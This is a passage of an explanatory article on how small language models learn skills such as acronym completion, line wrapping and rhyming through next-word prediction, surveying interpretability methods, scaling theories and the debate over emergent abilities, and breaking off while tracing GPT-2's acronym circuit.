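# Counting, acronyms and verse in small language models: skills learned from next-word prediction

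## Next-word training and the ways of studying what it produces

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Its makers train it only to predict the next piece, over billions of words of ordinary writing. Models with no other training can abbreviate a name, keep track of how long a line has become, or end a line of verse on a rhyme. Researchers have studied these skills mostly in small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted during training). Running a small model thousands of times takes little compute, and the model has few enough parts that a researcher can test them one by one.

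Three short prompts illustrate the skills. The first, "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", is an invented name followed by the first two letters of its acronym, and the right continuation is "L". *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) used 800 prompts of this kind, built from random common nouns so that the model could not rely on acronyms from its training data. To complete one, the model has to detect that two letters are already in place, find the third word and copy its initial.

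The second prompt is text with a fixed line width, as in old e-mails and plain-text books:

```
The harbour was quiet when the boat
came in, and nobody on the quay had
thought to light a lamp for the
```

The first two lines are each 35 characters long, and the third has reached 31. A three-letter word would still fit on the third line, but if the next word is "passengers", a line break has to come before it. Whether to break the line depends on the width of the earlier lines, the length of the current one, and the length of the next word, which has not been written yet.

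The third prompt is the first line of a couplet, such as "The winter rain came down all night,". A good second line makes sense and ends with a word that rhymes with "night", such as "light". Rhyming requires information about sound, which spelling only partly provides. For example, "height" rhymes with "night", but "weight" does not. Even larger models rhyme inconsistently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time.

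### Tokens, loss and the parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single letters or line breaks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the use of byte-pair encoding in GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. This scheme starts from single bytes and merges strings that often occur together, and it gave GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rarer words are split into pieces. "Cane", for example, becomes a capital C (with the space before it) and "ane", and García-Carrasco and colleagues picked only nouns that split in this way. Most common words, however, are single tokens, which give the model no record of their letters, length or sound. The model has to learn whatever it can do with initials, character counts or rhymes from the contexts in which tokens appear.

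Training scores the model at every token. Given the tokens s₁ to sₙ₋₁, the model puts out a probability for each possible next token, and the loss is

−log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

that is, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and complete certainty in the right token costs nothing. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a better model gives "sugar" a higher probability and so has a lower loss. The training procedure averages the loss over many tokens, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to fresh text.

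GPT-2 and all the other models in this field are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector then serves as a running record at that token's position. Every component reads from the record and adds its own output to it. Its name is the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, the 117-million-parameter version, has 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, the heads of layer i change the stream x by simple addition:

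xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ),

where hᵢⱼ is the output of head j. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out, or swap it for another, and leave the rest of the sum alone.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. It has no access to later tokens. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ.

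Many experiments report the logit difference, which is the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one. On the 800 acronym prompts, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference between the right letter and the highest-scoring wrong letter was 2.22. Since e^2.22 is about 9.2, the right letter was typically about nine times as probable as that wrong letter.

### In what sense the skills are untaught

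OpenAI trained GPT-2 without giving it exercises in acronyms or marking which tokens in its training text were answers. The model was trained "simply to predict the next word", according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), but the variety of the text meant that this goal contained "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". Radford and colleagues list some for translation, including one in which a speaker who hates the word "perfume" finds it somewhat better in French, "parfum". Predicting "parfum" lowers the model's loss, so training favors learning some French, although nothing labels the sentence as a translation.

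All three prompts follow patterns found in ordinary text. Articles give an organisation's full name and then its initials in brackets, poems rhyme, and plain-text books break their lines at a fixed width. Such books are common in training data; *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) lists Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, among the 22 sources of one widely used collection.

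Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform the tasks its text demonstrates, because doing so improves its predictions. They tested this by giving GPT-2 tasks without training it further. On a set of questions about short passages, the largest version matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 training examples. An "untaught" skill is therefore one learned without labelled examples. The model may still have seen the skill demonstrated many times in its training text, and it may have either extracted a rule or stored the examples.

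### Clean cases, and small models whose training went further

GPT-2 fits this description well. Its training text, WebText, contains about 8 million documents (40 gigabytes) that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. The links stop in December 2017, before text written by language models was common on the web. The main drawback is that OpenAI released only a subset of WebText, so outsiders cannot search all of it for a particular acronym or couplet.

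*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) removes that drawback. Its 16 models were trained on public text, eight sizes on a collection called the Pile and the same eight on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. Biderman and colleagues also published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training, along with tools to reconstruct the text it had been trained on by then. A researcher can therefore check whether a string was in the data and find roughly when a skill appeared.

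Newer small models score higher on most tests, but many of them had a teacher. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, trained its 2- and 9-billion-parameter models in this way "instead of next token prediction". The loss becomes

Σₓ −P_T(x | context) log P_S(x | context),

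where P_T is the larger model's probability for token x and P_S the smaller one's. Ordinary training is the special case in which all of P_T sits on the token that really came next. After "The winter rain came down all night," and most of a second line, ordinary text supplies one ending. A teacher supplies a probability for "light", "sight", "bright" and every other word at once. The help is considerable: in a trial with a 2-billion-parameter model and 500 billion tokens, distillation raised the average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7.

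A distilled model that rhymes is good evidence that a small network can hold the skill, but weaker evidence that plain next-word training would have produced it, since the teacher model may already have had it. The same reservation applies to the whole Gemma 3 family, from 1 billion parameters up. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distilling every size using the teacher's probabilities on 256 sampled tokens at each position. The first generation, described in *Gemma* (2024), is closer to plain next-word training, with a base model that learned from web documents, mathematics and code.

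A further difficulty is that a mechanism in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 may have formed in a network eight times as large. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by removing parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then trained what remained on the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The model card that NVIDIA hosts lists up to 9 trillion tokens of training text.

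Qwen3 is a complicated case because earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of tokens of its training text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). This text went into the base models, which have had only the first, predictive stage of training. A Qwen3 base model has therefore been trained on many tasks set out explicitly as tasks. In later training, the team used distillation for the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

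| Small model | Training text for the base model | Target at each token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M to 1.5B | 40 GB of web pages | the actual next token | Radford and colleagues |
| Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | about 300 billion tokens | the actual next token | Biderman and colleagues |
| Gemma, 2B | 3 trillion tokens | the actual next token | *Gemma* |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2 trillion tokens | a larger model's probabilities | *Gemma 2* |
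| Gemma 3, 1B | 2 trillion tokens | a larger model's probabilities | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | up to 9 trillion tokens | two larger models' outputs, after pruning | Meta |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 1.7B | 36 trillion tokens, partly machine-written | the actual next token | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |

Gemma, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 also come in instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further on requests and good replies. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared 23 models and found that a vector meant to change a verse's rhyme had more effect on the instruction-tuned models than on the others.

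Some of the smallest models learned only from machine-written text. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on about 2 million children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*. A 28-million-parameter model continued a test story more coherently than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 did. However, *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) found that such stories repeat the same word sequences far more than ordinary training text does, and that models trained on this sort of text are coherent only on prompts that resemble it, so the comparison with GPT-2 doesn't show that size hardly matters.

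### What each method can show

The five main ways of studying a skill are behavioural tests, probes, ablation, patching and steering. Methods later in this list can generally support more specific claims about mechanism. The largest step is from probes to ablation, because ablation, patching and steering all change what happens inside the model.

Behaviour means the model's output on test prompts. It is the only direct evidence that a skill exists, and tests with invented names can make rote recall very unlikely. However, behaviour reveals little about how the model reaches the answer. A model could complete "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" with L by locating the third word after "The", or by copying the last capital letter before the opening bracket without counting words.

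A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained one to identify the speech sounds in a word from the vector for its token in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The study is a convenient illustration because it applies several methods to one skill, although the model is pruned, distilled and instruction-tuned, so it is not a clean case of next-word training. The probe was right for about 96 per cent of single-token words, but a probe has parameters of its own and can learn part of the answer without relying on information in the model's vectors. The same kind of probe trained on random vectors scored 42 per cent, and the difference between the two scores is the evidence that the model's vectors contain information about speech sounds.

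Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts. Averaging disrupts the model less, because it keeps what the prompts have in common and discards only what distinguishes them. Trott describes a case that shows why ablation is necessary. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, certain heads connected an ambiguous word such as "lamb" with the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb". The connection strengthened at the same point in training as the model began to separate the two meanings. This suggested that the heads were involved, but the timing could have been a coincidence. Trott and a colleague then disabled the heads, and the model did worse at separating the meanings than when they disabled random heads.

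Negative results from ablation are less informative, because models often have several components that can do the same job. McLaughlin and colleagues found three heads in the Llama model with nearly identical attention patterns. When all three were set to zero, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token and instead assembled words from pieces, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush". Leaving any one of the three intact restored the original ability, so an experimenter who had removed only one would have seen no loss and might have dismissed it as irrelevant. Ablation can also overstate a component's role in rhyming, since removing a component that supports many tasks will damage rhyming along with the others.

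Activation patching is a more selective method. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" and "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK", then copies one component's activity from the second run into the first. If the score for L, the correct next letter in the first prompt, drops, that component carries information about the third word. García-Carrasco and colleagues used this method to trace the acronym skill to eight of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. McLaughlin and colleagues patched between a request for rhymes with "clean", where the model's top prediction was "keen", and one for rhymes with "track", where it was "back". One head scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the full effect, while the next highest score was 0.19 and the average was 0.002.

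The components that patching can reveal depend on the pair of prompts. Swapping "Lender" for "Tandem" cannot reveal a component that tracks the number of letters already written, because that number is the same in both prompts. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments in which they changed the earlier words or the earlier letters.

In steering, researchers add a vector they have chosen. McLaughlin and colleagues took the word's vector for "leet", subtracted the direction their probe found for its vowel, and added the direction for the vowel in "bed". As they made this change larger, the model's suggested rhymes tended to switch from the first vowel to the second. Because the experimenters had predicted this shift, it is strong evidence that the directions the probe found influence rhyming.

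Steering may make a model's activity stronger than it ever is when the model reads ordinary text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, multiplied the activity of rhyme features by 7, a figure chosen by manual search. (A feature is a direction in the model's activity that stands for one recognisable thing.) Patching has an advantage here because everything it inserts comes from a real prompt. A claim supported by both methods is safer than one supported by only one of them.

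### Why readable information may go unused

Counting illustrates the gap between a probe and the interventions. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests Qwen2.5 models on lists in which one item recurs. Qwen2.5-1.5B answers 8 when the correct count is 10, while the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models answer correctly. Yet a probe can read the correct count at every layer. In the middle and later layers, it reads the count more cleanly from lists of repeated items, which the model miscounts, than from lists of different items, which the model counts correctly.

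A probe can find the count even when the model answers wrongly, because the researcher fits the probe to find the count wherever it lies in the residual stream. The model's later layers have fixed weights and respond only to the directions those weights pick out. The count may lie along a direction that has little effect on those layers, or its effect may be outweighed by a larger contribution from elsewhere. Something like this second case seems to happen in another model from the same study. On one prompt, 10 was among its five leading candidates at layers 14 to 16, but 8 ranked above it.

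Only an intervention can establish which stored information affects a model's answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a probe recovered the running count from the last token of the prompt at every depth examined, in all six models. Editing the count at that position barely changed the answer. Shifting the count in the middle layers at the positions of all the listed items changed the answer correspondingly, though only within a limited range.

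## Why reducing prediction error produces particular skills

Next-word training builds up whatever lowers the loss, so a skill's value in training is the size of that reduction. For example, suppose a plain-text book has a fixed line width and one line break in every 38 tokens. A model that has learned only this frequency gives a break a probability of 1/38, or 0.026, at every position. If a slightly better model gives 0.05 where a break is due, and more training raises that to 0.40, the loss on each of those tokens falls from −ln 0.05 = 3.00 to −ln 0.40 = 0.92. This is a reduction of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms).

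Over a line of 38 tokens, that reduction averages about 0.055 nats per token. A model also lowers its loss by about 0.026 nats on each of the other tokens in the line if it stops assigning a 2.6 per cent probability to a break that cannot come yet. In a mixed collection of text, both reductions are tiny. If one token in a thousand came from wrapped text, the better predictions at the breaks would lower the average loss by 0.000055 nats, and nobody could tell from the overall loss whether the model had the skill.

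Text that the model already predicts well also hardly changes its parameters. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope is −0.95 when p is 0.05, but only −0.01 when p is 0.99. Text the model still predicts badly therefore has more influence on what it learns next.

### Learning skills in order of use

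Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this kind of bookkeeping into a theory. They wanted to reconcile two observations: the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, yet some abilities seem to switch on at a particular size. They assumed that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills, which they called quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Models learn the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which text calls on the skills follows a power law. A randomly chosen token needs the k-th skill with probability

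p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a token costs b nats while the model lacks the skill it needs, and a nats afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = Σ_{k≤n} a p_k + Σ_{k>n} b p_k = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k.

The last sum is the share of tokens that need a skill the model doesn't have. Replacing it with an integral, and using the fact that k^−(α+1) integrates from n to infinity to n^−α/α, gives

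L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The excess loss falls smoothly, as n^−α, where n is the number of skills learned, even though the model learns each skill in one step. With α = 0.4, the 100th skill appears in text about 1/630 as often as the first (100^1.4 ≈ 631), and a model has to learn 5.7 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and the excess loss follows the same power law in size. However, if the number of training steps a skill needs is inversely proportional to its frequency, the 100th skill takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first.

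Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had designed to fit it. They built 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string had an odd or even sum. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law for α = 0.4. In small networks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss over all of them fell smoothly. The mechanism can therefore produce a smooth curve, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does so in language.

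Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for skills in a real language model. The gradient for a token shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the Pythia suite predicted correctly and with a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above 0.90), and sorted them into 400 clusters using the angle between every pair of gradients. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason. A few clusters were more abstract. One contained places where the model continued a numerical sequence, even though the right answer was a different number in many of them. This is what one would hope to see if counting upwards were a single skill.

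The evidence that language modelling as a whole divides up in this way is weak. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, and for most tokens it fell at several sizes rather than one. Their theory is that such a token depends on several skills, but their clustering method assigns each token to only one. They also clustered only easy tokens, which contribute little to the average loss. Most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which means the models gave them probabilities between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

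The sizes of the clusters offer a rough numerical check of the theory. The Pythia models' loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, so the frequency of skills should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. The slope estimated from the clusters was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with many other slopes. Michaud and colleagues called discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and allowed that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. The least contentious part of the theory is that models tend to learn rarely useful skills late.

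### Skills that make other skills easier

Some skills are harder than others and some depend on others, so frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which a network learns them. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can get x⁸ by squaring three times, which is far easier than finding x⁸ directly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) use this example in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They model the time to acquire a skill as proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given what the network can already do.

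In a test of this idea on 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty, networks tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on one task. When one task built on another, the order could change with how common each was in the data. Networks learned the parent task first when the two were about equally common. When the dependent tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent task.

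*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a mixture of tasks can make one of them easier to learn. The study trained tiny transformers on nested expressions with the operations maximum, median and sum modulo 26. Models trained on sums alone needed at least twice as many parameters to succeed as models trained on sums mixed with other operations, although the mixture contained fewer sums. The mixed models' vectors for the number tokens put the numbers in order and separated odd from even, which probably made sums easier to learn. The vectors in the sum-only models showed no such structure, which suggests that those models were storing an addition table.

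Both et al. checked this with a model that was too small to learn sums when trained only on sums. They trained it on maximum and median first, then gradually replaced these with sums. The model began to learn sums at once, and it kept the ordered number vectors it had developed from maximum and median even as it forgot those operations. Ordinary text is also a mixture, and a far more varied one. The minimum model size for learning a skill therefore depends on the training text as well as the model.

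### Why small models lose rare skills

A model may also meet a skill, begin to learn it and then lose it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^r + B/D^s,

where L₀ is the part that no model can remove, and A, B, r and s are constants fitted to experiments. More text shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves A/N^r untouched. If the formula holds that far out, there is a part of the text that a small model would fail to learn however long it trained, while a larger one would succeed.

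Huang and colleagues worked out which features a simple linear model keeps when it learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features. It keeps those with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the error the feature removes when the task comes up. Suppose one feature removes 10 units of error in 0.1 per cent of examples, and another removes 0.1 units in half of them. Their utilities are 0.01 and 0.05, so if the model has room for only one of them, it keeps the common feature, even though the rare one removes 100 times as much error when it applies.

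During training, this makes the model repeatedly learn and forget the rare task. An example of the task moves the parameters towards the feature it needs. The next batches contain only common tasks, which move the same parameters back before the rare task appears again. A wider model has already fitted the common tasks, so their gradients are small, as follows from the slope p − 1 above. It therefore keeps part of what it learned from the rare example and builds on it the next time the task appears.

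To test whether language models behave this way, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two tasks into the text that were unlikely to appear elsewhere in it. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave them a hidden numerical structure. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and an answer, which depended on a comparison in one task and on modular addition in the other. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples out of training, so a model that had only memorized the other half would fail on them.

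The rate of insertion ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower insertion rates than smaller ones, and they also succeeded on unseen examples. For modular addition, only the larger models generalised, and only at the higher rates. Huang and colleagues then kept the overall rate constant and changed the spacing, so that examples arrived either one per batch or in bursts up to 100 batches apart. Wider gaps led to a higher loss on the task. Forgetting between bursts can explain this result, which frequency alone cannot.

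The gradient measurements support the same conclusion, but less clearly. In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the direction that would improve the comparison task (0 means no overlap). The overlap varied widely between batches, so ordinary text kept disturbing the parameters the task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was practically zero, with a spread of 0.02. These figures come from selected neurons in the first layer and from one artificial task, and the smaller model's spread is nearly as large as its average.

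Knowledge of facts fades in a similar way. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes experiments in which researchers inserted new facts into the model's training text. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when the fact appeared, faded as training continued on other text, and jumped again when the fact reappeared. It faded faster after exact repeats than after paraphrases.

If Huang and colleagues are right, a small GPT-2 or Pythia model may lack a skill because it appeared too rarely in the training text for the model to retain it between appearances, and not because the model is too small to hold the mechanism. Making the skill more frequent in the text might then take less compute than enlarging the model. Their experiments don't show what happens when a small model is trained on far more than 210 billion tokens, as many recent ones have been.

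### From word frequencies to longer patterns

A model first learns what is useful for predicting nearly every token. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tracked this across more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models' probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which measure how often a word followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. When n = 1, this is the word's frequency, and when n = 5, it depends on the four preceding words.

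Early in training, the models' predictions resembled simple word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then triples, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the predictions moved towards the statistics of longer sequences, they moved away from those of shorter ones, and larger models moved further away. The same progression appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of network that process earlier text without a transformer's attention, so attention cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is that short patterns recur so often that learning them brings the largest early reduction in prediction error.

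Three quantities (a word's frequency, its five-word probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it) accounted for up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' word probabilities. The test sentences did not occur in the training text, so the figure does not come from recall of those sentences. The high figure still leaves room for rules, because a correlation over ordinary sentences doesn't show what a model does in the few places where a rule matters. A five-word window doesn't include the width of earlier lines or the rhyme word of the previous line, and it doesn't help predict the initials of an invented name. A model's probabilities could therefore fit the three quantities almost perfectly whether the model had all of these skills or none of them.

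### The same training with a different seed

A model's parameters start as random numbers determined by a value called the seed. On ordinary text, the seed makes very little difference to a model's predictions. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models from six seeds each, on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the predictions of any two of them had a correlation of at least 0.93.

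The random seed can determine whether a small model learns a particular skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test gave the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. All ten runs solved it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs never solved it, and the successful runs learned it at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

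Because *Pythia* was saved regularly during training, Baherwani and colleagues could compare the first snapshot that solved the task with the one before it. They ran both on the same prompt and copied attention patterns from the later snapshot into the earlier one. (An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much a head draws on each earlier token.) They then ranked the heads by how much each copied pattern raised the probability of the right number. With the patterns from the top 16 heads, the earlier snapshot recovered most of the later one's performance, so it could already do the rest of the task once its heads attended to the right tokens. Two of these heads had spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier snapshot. In the later one, one head attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

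This is good causal evidence because the intervention makes the skill appear earlier instead of just damaging it. The evidence covers a small set of copying and pattern-completion tasks, mostly judged on single prompts.

A model learns which positions to attend to through something like a search. Baherwani and colleagues studied this search in artificial tasks where they knew the correct positions. In one task, each output depended on 3 of 16 input positions, which allows 560 combinations. The model learned the outputs one at a time, in jumps. When the researchers nudged the attention scores towards the correct positions, the long stretches without improvement disappeared and the model learned almost immediately. Adding attention heads helped more than enlarging each one, as long as the heads were above a minimum size. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language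 account of the same work, compares heads to lottery tickets because a larger model has more of them and is therefore more likely to find the pattern, and to find it early.

Training runs with different seeds can perform equally well on ordinary text yet differ in skills, because a skill that lowers the loss by only a few hundred-thousandths of a nat per token has no visible effect on the average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed this directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values 80 times, and each time continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. The training losses of the 80 runs had a smooth distribution with one peak. But when questions made up 10 per cent of the text, scores on a multiple-choice test fell into two groups, one near zero because the models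 had failed to learn the answer format, and one at or above the level of guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format from the same mixture.

### Whether skills appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that large models had and small models lacked. Performance rose sharply with size, and the rise could not have been extrapolated from the small models' results. Part of the sharpness comes from how answers are scored. If a model has to produce a three-letter acronym and gets each letter right with probability 0.5, it gets all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per letter, it gets all three right 73 per cent of the time.

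| Probability of each letter | Loss per letter (nats) | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 34.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 72.9% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo base their argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* on this arithmetic. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, and errors are independent, exact-match accuracy is about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time as p rises and then climbs steeply. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of several sizes. Accuracy on long answers jumped with size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers declined smoothly. With more test problems,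 even the smallest models scored above chance, so some of the apparent zeros had come from tests too small to register rare successes.

Scores that give partial credit can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so a smooth decline in wrong digits need not mean a smooth improvement in arithmetic. The 2022 paper had already reported three tasks on which performance still jumped under partial-credit scores, though Schaeffer's team classes at least one score of this type as nonlinear.

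Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. On four sets of examination questions and word problems, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the two of these sets that were multiple-choice examinations, the probability given to the correct choice also began to rise at that point. Another continuous measure, the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities), was already improving before then, but Du and colleagues discount this because the score can improve without the model getting better at picking the right answer. These tests combine many skills, so a threshold on them doesn't carry over directly to acronyms or line breaks.

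Scoring cannot explain cases where the loss itself drops sharply. Minniti and colleagues cite two from earlier research. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, form just as the model's ability to use its context jumps. Attention patterns that follow grammar also appear during a brief fall in loss. Baherwani and colleagues' copying task looks like a third case, since in one 410-million-parameter run the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6.

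However, a graph of probabilities can make learning look more sudden than it was. If a probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.6, the graph shows a flat line and then a leap, while the loss falls in fairly even steps, from 6.9 to 4.6, 2.3 and 0.5. Widely spaced snapshots can have the same effect. *Pythia*'s later snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, or roughly 2 billion tokens, so a change that looks instantaneous could have happened gradually between two of them. The patching experiment is still strong evidence of what the models learned, but the graph is weaker evidence of how suddenly they learned it.

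Zhao and colleagues avoided the first problem by measuring loss as well as exact match. They trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs could handle the longer numbers and others could not. The runs still split into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Some networks therefore did have the skill while others lacked it, at least when trained only on addition.

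With so many runs at each size, they could also see where a sudden jump comes from. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size before the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained one model per size would have seen a jump at a size that depended on the seed. One change was abrupt across all the runs. No network with fewer than three layers managed the longer sums, but some with three layers did. Three layers was therefore a true minimum, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

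Most comparisons of published models use one run per size, so they cannot separate such a minimum from luck. OpenAI, for example, released only one GPT-2 model at each size. Pythia has ten seeds at each size up to 410 million parameters, and Michaelov and colleagues used a set of independent copies of GPT-2 with five seeds each at 117 and 345 million parameters. The question can therefore be tested for the smallest models.

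## Acronyms: finding and copying first letters

GPT-2 Small completes "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" with "L" mainly through eight of its 144 attention heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues traced how information moves from the words of the name to the letter the model writes, in enough detail to explain the whole circuit (the components that together carry out the task) with one prompt.

They chose test words that would make the path easy to follow. From a public list of 6,775 common English nouns, they kept the 381 that GPT-2 splits after the capital letter, such as "Cane". Of all 17,576 three-letter combinations, the tokenizer split 2,740 into three separate letters. They dropped those containing Q, U or X, because few common nouns begin with these letters, and were left with 1,154 acronyms. For each of the 800 prompts, they drew one of these acronyms and picked a random noun for each letter,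 which gave names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper". The results also held for made-up words, each built from a capital letter and one to three random lower-case tokens.

GPT-2 receives the example as ten tokens, after a marker for the start of the text:

```
The | C|ane| K|nee| L|ender| (|C|K
```

"Lender" opens with the token " L", which includes a space, while the acronym uses "L" without one. These are different tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, with different vectors, so the model has to find the right capital and convert it to the form without the space.

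### Moving the letter

The model makes its prediction at the last token, "K", but all the information about the third word starts three or four tokens earlier, at " L" and "ender". To find out when it moves, García-Carrasco and colleagues patched in the residual stream from "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK", one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching at " L" lowered the logit difference by as much as 5, enough to turn a typical right answer into a wrong one. From layer 8 onwards, the drop came increasingly from patching at "K" instead. This suggests that the letter's identity starts to move from " L" to "K" at around layer 8.

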